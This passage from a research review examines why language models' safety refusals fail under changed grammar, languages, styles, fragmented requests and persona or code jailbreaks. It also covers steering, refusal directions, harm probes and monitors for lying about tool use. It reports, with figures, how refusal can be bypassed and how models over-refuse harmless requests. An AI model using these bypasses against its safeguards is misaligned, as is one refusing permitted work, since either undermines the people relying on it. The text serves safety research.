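Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, and ∇R is the direction of change in the earlier layer that would raise the refusal signal fastest. A high score means that strengthening the feature a little should make refusal more likely. Klerings and colleagues calculated the scores on harmful conditionals that the model had answered. They kept high-scoring features that were more active in commands than in conditionals, then chose among these by hand, looking for labels about grammar or phrasing.

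A feature in the fifth layer, labelled as responding to imperative verbs and to expressions about actions or commands, was the most effective. Gemma 2 2B had given harmful answers to 97 of the 700 harmful requests that were not commands. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model refused all 97. Three randomly chosen features, added at the same strength, produced refusals in about 18 per cent of cases on average. The command feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66 per cent of the harmless look-alikes it had previously answered, depending on the form. Weakening the feature in harmful commands rarely led to harmful answers.

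In the formula from the previous section, this means increasing the training cue without changing the request. Harmful requests flipped more often than harmless ones, which fits the "soft AND-gate". But their vocabulary could also have put the harmful requests closer to the threshold from the start, and the experiment does not separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of harm.

Beating random features is a fairly easy test. The researchers selected the command feature because it should raise the refusal signal, and set its strength to raise that signal as far as possible, so it is not very surprising that it did better than features chosen at random. A harder test would use features that score just as high but have nothing to do with commands.

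The feature may also not be purely grammatical. Other features that caused refusal in over 90 per cent of cases had labels such as "how to" phrases or phrases that suggest instructions. A request for instructions often carries more risk than a request for discussion, so a model could reasonably refuse it more often. Some of the apparent sensitivity to grammar may be sensitivity to whether the user wants a usable procedure.

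Content also influences refusal in this model. Lee, Breck and Arditi had used the same method on Gemma 2 2B without looking for grammatical features, and found features for infectious disease, scams and sexual content. Strengthening these features led to refusals that mentioned the corresponding danger. They describe their work as preliminary and say that it works on prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance. Klerings and colleagues kept only features that varied with grammar, so their search cannot show how much grammar matters compared with content.

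The main steering test covers one small model. Partial repeats in two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results. Steering with features related to instructions made Qwen refuse 97 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, along with 58 per cent of the harmless ones. For Llama, the figures were 98 and 44 per cent. Both models are still far smaller than leading systems.

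### Retraining on more varied requests

Klerings and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training data. Commands made up 59 to 87 per cent of the three open collections, and 96 to 97 per cent of the final sentences were in the active voice. In the data for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety examples were more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest, yet both models still had the weakness. The researchers suggest that the many commands elsewhere in the data outweighed the more balanced safety examples.

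They tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B from its pretrained state on three versions of a tenth of the Tulu 3 data. One version had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up 1 per cent of the data, written only as commands in one version and in varied grammatical forms in the other. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, by the any-of-ten count.

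| Form of request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

The conditional row is the study's best evidence for a missing value. Safety training on commands eliminated harmful answers to commands but reduced harmful answers to conditionals only from 90 to 85 per cent. With 100 requests and one training run for each version, that five-point difference could easily be chance. By this measure, the trained model responded to harmful conditionals much as a model with no safety training did. It is therefore hard to believe that it had a general value that conditionals merely failed to trigger.

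However, the any-of-ten count could be hiding a substantial effect on conditionals. If training had cut the chance of a harmful answer to a request from 60 to 20 per cent per attempt, the request would still have an 89 per cent chance of counting as answered.

The other rows are evidence against the narrowest version of a missing value, in which the model learned only to refuse harmful commands. Harmful compliance fell from 69 to 38 per cent for present-tense questions and from 76 to 40 per cent for future-tense ones, although the safety examples contained no questions. It fell by an even larger proportion for statements. So the model had learned something that carried over to new grammatical forms, though to very different degrees. Klerings and colleagues suggest that statements and commands may both express the harmful aim more openly. If so, the model responds to how openly a request shows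 its purpose, which is more closely related to harm than grammar is, but is not the same as harm.

A shortage of varied safety examples cannot fully explain the gap between commands and conditionals, because the model trained without any safety examples also had a gap between them.

Training on varied examples brought the share of harmful requests the model answered down to between 7 and 23 per cent in every form except commands, where it rose from zero to 23 per cent. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. The researchers point out that the model had seen fewer safety examples in command form, while most of its ordinary training data was still commands to obey. They had also dropped safety examples that the rewriting model repeatedly refused to reword, which may have removed some of the most blatant ones. Whatever the cause, a model that had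 learned a general disposition to refuse harmful requests should not have needed so many examples in command form to keep refusing commands.

The varied examples covered the same kinds of grammar as the test, so the fall from 85 to 8 per cent for conditionals does not show that the model learned to respond to harm. The researchers also did not report how often the retrained models refused the harmless look-alikes, and the past-tense experiments show that a lower rate of harmful answers can come with many more false refusals. A more informative experiment would leave conditionals out of the varied examples, then test the model on harmful and harmless conditionals.

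## Behavioural tests with other languages, styles and indirect requests

Changing the grammar of a request leaves most of its words in place, but translation replaces nearly all of them, and an indirect request may never state its harmful aim. Translated and indirect requests are harder for a model to understand, so when it fails on one, researchers have to rule out that it misunderstood the request before drawing conclusions about its values.

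### Requests in other languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of the harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text online, such as English and Russian, 78.9 per cent in seven languages with less, and 43.9 per cent in the six with the least, which included Swahili and Burmese. The fall was much steeper for Qwen 2.5 7B (from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent) than for Gemma 2 9B (from 94.5 to 70.3).

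In the six rarest languages, the models refused 9.8 per cent of harmless requests, so they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. But a refusal rate does not distinguish a dangerous reply from a rambling one that missed the point.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured comprehension as well as harm. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of an English-language web page that would help with the task. The model could decline, or fetch the page and then write an answer. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9 per cent of the requests in English and 67.4 per cent of those in the other languages.

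Fetching a page does no harm by itself, but the models had instructions to check first that the request was appropriate and safe. A general tendency to use the tool more in Igbo does not explain the increase. Four models whose weights are not public fetched the page for about 95 per cent of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1 per cent in English to 73.3 per cent in Igbo. Bad translation explains little of the increase. When the researchers kept only the Igbo translations that passed their strictest check, the average increase across all ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points.

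The closed models and the small open models behaved differently after fetching the page. The low-resource languages in this table, which have little text online, are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Language of request | Fetched the page (%) | Harmful answers after fetching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | English | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Four small open models | Low-resource | 92.1 | 52.7 |
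| Four closed models | English | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| Four closed models | Low-resource | 70.9 | 60.7 |

The small models gave fewer harmful answers in the low-resource languages because they often failed to understand the requests. In a separate test, Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise the aim of each request in English. The small models were right for 99.2 per cent of the English requests, but for only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent of those in the low-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about a quarter of their answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2 to 22.0 per cent. When the small models understood a request, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English (71.0 per cent against 67.9, excluding requests for copyrighted text).

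The closed models understood more of the requests and became more harmful. Incomprehension does not easily explain this, because a harmful answer has to address what the user asked. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a study of models that take spoken requests, uses the same reasoning. When speakers mixed languages, the models understood fewer of the matched harmless requests, yet their harmful compliance rate rose from 16.39 to 20.92 per cent.

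Another experiment by Nawal and colleagues comes closest to holding comprehension fixed. They kept the request in English and the page in translation, and changed only the required language of the answer. Among requests for which the closed models fetched the page both times, harmful answers rose from 50.3 per cent when the answer had to be in English to 57.4 per cent when it had to be in the page's language. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

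The models had to understand the same request and page in both cases, so the difference must come from how they responded. They may have learned to refuse largely by producing particular English sentences, which become less likely when the answer has to be in another language. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 for Igbo and Swahili, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. If the habit of refusing in English were the whole explanation, the increase should have been at least as large for the rarer languages, unless the models wrote them too badly to give harmful answers.

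Translating only part of a request has a smaller effect. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated either the asking phrase or the harmful content of 190 harmful English requests into Chinese or Spanish. In three of four comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the models refused about 5 percentage points less often when the harmful content was translated than when the asking phrase was. None of these three differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap was 13.7 points for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish and almost zero for GPT-5.4-mini. The two parts differ in length, so the comparison changes how much text is translated as well as which part. Chinese and Spanish are also among the languages in which Aziz and colleagues found little drop in refusal.

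### Safety scores and safety instructions across languages

A model can score low on a safety test in another language partly because it doesn't understand the questions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, tested 14 models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, three minority languages of China. The benchmark measures safety with multiple-choice questions translated from Chinese, and also tests basic language and reasoning skills. Average scores for both were lowest in Mongolian (47.7 out of 100 for safety and 31.7 for basic skills) and highest in Uyghur (56.5 and 46.9), as we would expect if the models mainly failed to understand the questions.

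Individual models do not fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-32B scored 73.3 for safety in Tibetan and 37.9 in Uyghur, although its basic skills were better in Uyghur. Mistral 7B scored 30.5 in Tibetan and 68.6 in Uyghur, although its basic skills were about equally poor in both. These gaps look more like habits in choosing answers than differences in understanding or values. Li and colleagues conclude that safety training does not transfer reliably to these languages, but they give no scores for the same questions in Chinese, so their results do not show how much the change of language reduced safety. Choosing the safe option in a quiz is also a different task from refusing a harmful request.

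Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports a more dramatic result, that a safety intervention helped in eight languages and backfired or had no effect in eight others. The main experiment consisted of 1,174 simulated conversations in 16 languages, each among ten AI agents in a residential facility where an authority becomes increasingly coercive. The intervention was an instruction, always in English, that told some or all of the agents to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui measured the outcome by counting words and symbols:

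collective pathology = private thoughts + sexual content − protective language

Each term is standardised, so that it shows how far a conversation lies from the average.

The index was 2.49 lower in English when all ten agents had the instruction than when none did, but 1.87 higher in Dutch and 0.77 higher in Japanese. Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index rose or fell, so some separation between the two groups was inevitable. In the eight languages where it rose, the overall trend was not significant. The difference between the groups came entirely from private thoughts, which the agents marked with brackets or asterisks. The groups did not differ significantly in how the instruction changed sexual content or protective language.

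The claim that the instruction made agents more harmful in half of the languages is therefore exaggerated. In some of those languages, it led agents to write down more private thoughts, which Fukui regards as a sign of withdrawal. In a follow-up with three families of models, the rise in Japanese occurred only in certain models. Because the experiment tested an instruction in the prompt, it also provides little evidence on whether a disposition acquired in training depends on language.

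### Styles and sentence patterns

Language models can learn to associate a subject with the grammar in which it usually appears. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. A model with 7 billion weights completed 92 per cent of the facts correctly when they appeared in their usual pattern, and 51 per cent when the pattern came from another subject. When key words were replaced with their opposites but the usual pattern was kept, the figure was 90 per cent.

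The researchers then tested whether such patterns affect refusal. They took 1,000 harmful requests, added text with patterns from other parts of the training data, and gave them to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The model refused 40 per cent of the original requests. With the most effective addition, which came from a reasoning dataset that contains no refusals, it refused 2.5 per cent. But some patterns from mathematical data raised refusals to as much as 78.5 per cent.

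Grammar alone cannot explain the drop to 2.5 per cent. When Shaib and colleagues replaced the words of that addition with synonyms but kept its grammatical pattern, the model still refused 35.7 per cent of requests, so the exact wording mattered much more than the pattern. Such an addition can also work as an instruction, which would make the model more likely to help. The experiment shows that refusal depends on text unrelated to the harm, but it doesn't show that sentence structure is the cause.

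Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied style patterns already present in harmful test requests, such as a demand for the answer as a list. Across seven benchmarks, these patterns made nearly all of the 36 models comply with harmful requests more often. The increase was associated with how much weight the model gave the style words relative to the rest of the request. The patterns that had this effect also overlapped more with the ordinary examples used to train the model to follow instructions.

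This overlap suggests that a style can weaken refusal because it is familiar. If a model was trained on thousands of harmless requests for lists, each followed by a helpful answer, the request for a list becomes a cue for helping. Under the choice rule from memory research, the list format makes a harmful request more similar to the events that compete with refusal. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a style made it more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style.

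Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds a small number of safety examples in the same mix of styles as the rest of the fine-tuning data. It preserved safety better than the alternatives across three models, six style settings and two real-world datasets. The added examples presumably weaken the link between the style and a helpful answer. As with other retraining, however, the improvement does not show whether the model already had a disposition that the style failed to trigger.

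### Aims the model has to infer

A user can also hide the aim of a request by spreading it over several pieces of text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. In the direct version, the whole request appeared somewhere in the text. In the indirect versions, it was split into two to four fragments, none of which stated the full aim. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question.

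The researchers report a *safety ratio*, the share of answers that received less than the top score for fulfilling the harmful request. It includes partial and confused answers as well as refusals. With no surrounding text, the average safety ratio was 100 per cent for direct requests and between 52 and 60 per cent for indirect ones. When the pieces of the request were scattered through 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from old books, the ratio was 95 per cent for direct requests and between 40 and 45 per cent for indirect ones.

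Safety training did not close this gap. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions of it that had received extra safety training:

| Model | Safety ratio, direct (%) | Safety ratio, indirect (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| With SafePATH | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Neither version gave a fully harmful answer to any direct request, but both gave some to indirect requests. They also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, so some of their improvement on indirect requests may come from refusing more often in general. The over-refusal test used ordinary prompts, and harmless requests split into fragments would have been a closer control.

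A model whose answer received the top score must have worked out the hidden aim, since the answer fulfilled a request that no single fragment stated. Safe answers are harder to interpret, because a model that failed to put the fragments together would also count as safe. To check this, the researchers split up harmless aims in the same way. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed between 95 and 100 per cent of them, even in long texts, while its safety ratio on harmful aims fell as low as 40 per cent. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

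This check did not include the two safety-trained models, which are much smaller and may not always have solved the puzzle. The original version of their model had a higher safety ratio on the hardest type of puzzle (47.5 per cent) than on the simplest (29.0), whereas the 15 larger models on average became less safe as the puzzles got harder. The small model may sometimes have given a safe answer because it had not solved the puzzle. The improvement from 34.2 to 82.3 per cent therefore cannot all count as better judgement about harm.

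A model can also work out what the user wants without recognising that it is harmful. Fu and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-oss-20b did before answering, and read that reasoning to classify its failures. With little reasoning, only 7 per cent of its answers to indirect requests were safe. It worked out the aim but did not identify it as harmful 72.7 per cent of the time, and gave a warning but then complied 20.3 per cent of the time. With the most reasoning, 76 per cent of answers were safe, and the two kinds of failure fell to 13.0 and 10.0 per cent respectively.

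The model's weights and the request were the same at each level, so the model must already have had something that could produce a safe answer to many of these requests. In most of the failures, the low setting had not triggered it, much as a pupil in the Toronto experiment could not recall a word until given its category. This is the best behavioural evidence in these studies for an untriggered disposition. It is weaker evidence for an untriggered value, because longer reasoning may simply make an implied aim explicit. A model that had only learned to refuse openly stated harmful requests could then refuse what it had just written down. The cases where the model gave a warning and then complied look different, since it had recognised the danger and something outweighed it.

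### Knowing what is unfamiliar to a model

Researchers often explain these failures by saying that safety training did not cover the form of the request. To check this, they need to know what the training covered. Aziz and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues both had to estimate how familiar each language was from the amount of text online. That amount does not show how many safety examples a developer wrote in Swahili, for example. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o speculative because they cannot confirm that it was trained on the dataset they took their patterns from.

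Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, faced this problem when they built a benchmark of *out-of-distribution* failures, meaning failures in situations unlike those in training. Existing models have been trained on vast collections of safety data, so finding several kinds of failure that are new to them would be a research project in itself. Developers would also probably train the next generation of models on any new failures the researchers found. The requests in such a benchmark could therefore soon stop being unfamiliar to models, with no outward sign of the change.

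To solve this, they trained their own monitors, classifiers that flag unsafe conversations, on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and lying about failed tool use. They used a language model to search samples of the training data for the features that were supposed to be absent. It usually reported them in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations, and most of those reports were mistakes. The monitors caught an average of 39 per cent of cases across the seven omitted kinds of failure, and adding a detector for unusual text raised this to 45 per cent.

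These results concern monitors rather than a model's own refusals, but the method would work for refusals too. Klerings and colleagues ran a small version of it when they gave a model safety examples only as commands. The method controls only the later stages of training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors' pretraining data may have included the excluded failures, but argue that this matters less because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training.

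Without such control, good behaviour is as hard to interpret as bad behaviour. If a new model refuses harmful requests in verse, in Yoruba and in scattered fragments, it may have a general disposition to refuse harm, or its developer may have read the same papers and added examples of each to the training data. A failure could likewise come from a form that the safety data never included, or from one that was common in the harmless requests the model was trained on, such as lists.

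### What answers can establish

Behavioural tests can rule out some explanations. For example, if a model gives a detailed answer to a harmful request, it understood the request. It is much harder to tell from these tests whether refusals come from a single internal signal of harm that weakens in unfamiliar languages, or from many separate habits, each tied to an alarming phrase and its closest translations. Either could produce the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured.

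Researchers could still look for differences by comparing individual requests instead of averages. If a single signal causes the refusals, then as the language becomes less familiar, the model should usually start answering the requests with the weakest signal in English first and those with the strongest last. If separate habits cause them, the order would depend on which phrases the model learned in each language. However, the most serious requests also tend to contain the most alarming words, so both kinds of model could fail in a similar order.

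## Measurements of harm recognition and refusal inside models

Researchers can use a model's activations to help decide whether its refusals depend on one internal signal or on many separate learned responses. In 2024 the evidence seemed to favour one signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found, in each, a single direction in activation space that largely controlled whether the model refused.

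### One direction for refusal

Chat software surrounds a user's request with markers that show where the request ends and the model's answer begins. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations at the markers after the request, and subtracted the average for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. This gave one direction for each layer and marker, and they kept the one that worked best when they erased it from the activations or added it to them. Erasing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests and had little effect on the models' other abilities. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

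Later findings are more complicated. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusals. Different reasons for declining therefore seem to lead to a shared final step.

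Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, and their models refused nearly all of the harmful ones. The direction they found could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, so we can learn little from it about what leads a model to refuse.

### Telling harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by taking activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, where they suspected that refusal forms.

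The researchers first located two clusters of activations from requests the model had handled correctly: harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes lay closer to the cluster of requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the last token of the prompt, they lay closer to the cluster of requests that had received the same response.

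The last token of the instruction therefore seems to track harm, and the end of the prompt seems to track the coming response. Zhao and colleagues point out that the second result could also mean that the model misjudges the harm by the time it reaches the end of the prompt. They also examined neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction showed the pattern for harm in every model, so a researcher who looked a few tokens away could easily have missed it.

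The *harmfulness direction* runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one at the last token of the instruction. The *refusal direction* comes from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse it, so the harmfulness direction may just be a second refusal direction.

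Zhao and colleagues designed the *reply inversion task* to test this. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A judgement that the request is harmful now calls for a word of agreement, so raising harm and raising refusal should have opposite effects. Their conference slides give the pattern of results:

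| Request | Answer without steering | After steering by harmfulness | After steering towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (harmfulness added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (harmfulness reversed) | No |

Changing the harmfulness signal changed the model's verdict on both harmless and harmful requests. The refusal result on harmless requests is weak evidence, because the answer was already "No" and would have stayed "No" even if the refusal direction had no effect. On harmful requests, the refusal direction did have an effect, but an odd one. Taken literally, "No" means that the request could not cause harm, and a model that was really declining would not have answered the question. The simplest interpretation is that this direction makes negative words more likely, whatever the question. That supports the claim that the direction isn't a judgement of harm, but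 it also suggests that the direction is more like a habit of wording than a decision to refuse.

The steering result on ordinary harmless requests matters more for the question of missing values. Boosting harm recognition made the models refuse these requests, which should not have happened if harm had no influence on refusal. This counts against the simplest kind of missing value in the three models tested (Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3). However, *HARC* found that in Llama 3.1 8B the directions for harm recognition and refusal are closely aligned in the middle layers and separate only in later ones, so steering in a middle layer could raise refusal directly. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the two directions had different effects in the reply inversion results.

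Zhao and colleagues also used the harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which they tested on successful jailbreaks, including requests that used persuasion. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of the persuasive prompts, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. So for most of these prompts, Qwen2's activations contained evidence of harm that its answer did not reflect.

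### Different failures, different signals

Other failures do seem to involve a loss of the harm signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues measured both signals during three kinds of successful jailbreak, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona left the harm signal strong and suppressed the refusal signal, as in some of the cases Zhao and colleagues found. Those that reworded the request had the opposite effect. Those that presented the request as computer code suppressed both signals, so the activations resembled those for harmless requests.

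A model can therefore answer a harmful request whether or not its activations represent the request as harmful. The reworded requests are the most puzzling case, because the model answered them even though the refusal signal was strong at the end of the prompt.

Chua and colleagues then looked at activations during the first 32 tokens of the answer. They computed a new harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and a new refusal direction from the difference between refusals and harmful answers. Both signals became strong once the model had started writing in response to the persona and rewording jailbreaks. They were weaker with the code jailbreaks, though still distinguishable from those in harmless answers. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change its response.

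The measurement shows that, while the model was writing the answer, it had information available that could have been used to stop it. Saying that the model "recognises" harm may be too strong. The new harmfulness direction is defined by what separates harmful text from harmless text, so harmful text should score highly on it even if the model represents only what the text is about.

### Coupling the two signals

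HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is the training method that Chua and colleagues built on these findings. For each harmful training request, it adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

Each signal is the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the corresponding direction, and m is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose m is 0.5, the harm signal is 0.6 and the refusal signal is 0.2. The harm signal adds nothing to the penalty and the refusal signal adds 0.3, so training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, the penalty is the sum of any positive signals, which pushes both down towards zero. HARC applies the same penalties to the start of the answer. It also trains the model on sample refusals and discourages changes to its answers to harmless requests.

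The researchers compared HARC with plain fine-tuning on the same requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that jailbroken models answered, both averaged over four jailbreaks and for the code jailbreak alone. It also shows the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the models refused.

| Model | Training | Four jailbreaks (%) | Code jailbreak (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
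| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

Plain fine-tuning made the models safer but also caused many more false refusals, while HARC improved safety without that increase. This is what we would expect if HARC connects refusal to something in the model that already tracks harm, while plain fine-tuning partly teaches the model to refuse in response to alarming words. A rival method called RepBend produced even fewer harmful answers, but it refused 88 per cent of the harmless requests on Llama and all of them on Qwen.

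The code jailbreak fits the same explanation. HARC helped least there, which Chua and colleagues attribute to the lack of a harm signal, since the method strengthens an existing signal rather than creating one. On the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, however, HARC reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 68.8 to 24.2 per cent, so larger models may have more of a signal to strengthen.

Still, HARC's penalty does not make refusal depend on harm recognition. The training labels determine which requests count as harmful, and the method raises each signal separately on those requests. A model whose refusals had nothing to do with harm could also learn to satisfy the penalty. The harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned after training, but training both signals on the same examples could also produce that alignment. HARC's success therefore makes it more plausible that the original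 model had a harm signal that was poorly connected to refusal, but it does not prove that the model was disposed to act on that signal.

### A mechanism for writing harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied a model's weights instead of its activations to find out what it uses to write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse. For each weight, they estimated how much less probable the model's harmful answers would become if that weight were set to zero. They then set the weights that contributed most to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

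The group made up only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Without those weights, the models produced far less harmful content under every jailbreak in the main tests and kept most of their other abilities. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models refused more often.

Weights that the researchers identified from examples of malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions on physical harm. The weights identified for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for harmful content and trivia questions had almost no overlap. Different kinds of harmful answer therefore rely partly on the same weights.

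The altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. At first they tended to refuse even these tasks, so the researchers had to bypass the refusals to measure these abilities. Damaging the weights for refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation* and take it as evidence that two abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

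Recognising harm, declining to help and producing harmful content thus appear to be partly separate. Orgad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on successive versions of Olmo 3. Up to the end of ordinary fine-tuning, the separation between harmful writing and other abilities depended mostly on refusal, and it collapsed when the researchers removed refusal. From preference training onwards, they could impair harmful writing even in models that could not refuse. Safety training may therefore do more than teach models to refuse, although the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate its effects from those of extra training in general.

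A model that has lost the ability to write malware may be safer, but the loss does not give it a value against writing malware. A drop in harmful answers can come from lost ability alone, and distinguishing this from a change in values requires separate tests of what the model detects as harmful and when it refuses.

### Refusal directions in several languages

If one disposition produces refusals in many languages, a refusal direction computed from one language should also affect refusals in the others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests. Removing any one of them raised compliance with harmful requests to about 90 per cent or more in all the languages where the models normally refused. Gemma 2 9B already complied with about 58 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, and this also rose above 90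 per cent.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the experiment with English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English and Belarusian directions worked in all four languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no measurable effect in any language, including their own.

This failure is only limited evidence against a shared mechanism. Subtracting the averages reveals a refusal direction only if the model refuses many of the harmful requests, so the method is unlikely to find one in Bashkir if the model rarely refuses in that language. Removing the English direction brought compliance close to 100 per cent in Bashkir and Tajik too, so the few refusals in those languages apparently depended on the same direction as refusals in English. This is a weak test, however, because the models already refused so little in those languages.

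In their study of refusal in 23 languages, Aziz and colleagues also computed a direction in the models' activations from ten languages with plenty of text online, and used it to score requests in Swahili, Burmese and other low-resource languages. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the models seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower than in English and similar languages. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though more of it had to be added in the low-resource languages.

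This looks very much like an untriggered value, because the signal is present but below the threshold. However, Aziz and colleagues computed what they call a harmfulness direction by the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used to find a refusal direction. This weakens the argument, because adding the direction may have caused refusal directly, without any recognition of harm.

Their practical remedy has a similar limitation, because it uses a small classifier to provide the link between harm and refusal that the model itself may lack. The classifier labels each request as harmful or harmless based on the activations, and the method then adds the direction to harmful requests and removes it from harmless ones. In the low-resource languages, this widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points in the unmodified models to 54.5.

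*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a less hopeful result. Prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the directions associated with safety in English, whether the prompts were literal translations or adapted to the local culture. This evidence is correlational. The two findings are partly compatible, because a weak signal can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

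### What a readable harm signal shows

Much of the case for untriggered values relies on harm signals that researchers can read from activations, but these signals may not reflect harm at all. Wang and colleagues trained probes that were over 98 per cent accurate on familiar datasets but could fail on unfamiliar ones, even in larger models. With one training set, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B correctly classified only about 0.5 per cent of harmful requests from two unfamiliar collections.

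A probe that is wrong 99.5 per cent of the time must be using some cue in the wrong direction, and that cue may well have been grammar. The harmful examples in this training set came from a collection of forbidden questions and the harmless ones from a collection of instructions, while the unfamiliar harmful requests were mostly phrased as instructions. A probe that had learned to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would label most of those requests harmless.

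Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports much better results. In 12 small models, a direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples reached an average AUROC of 0.982. It also worked on three collections that were not used in the fitting, including one of harmless requests with sinister vocabulary. Both training sets consisted largely of instructions, so the probe could not rely on the difference between questions and commands. But almost all the harmful examples originally ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did. The probe could have relied on punctuation, which alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, if Llorente-Saguer had not removed it.

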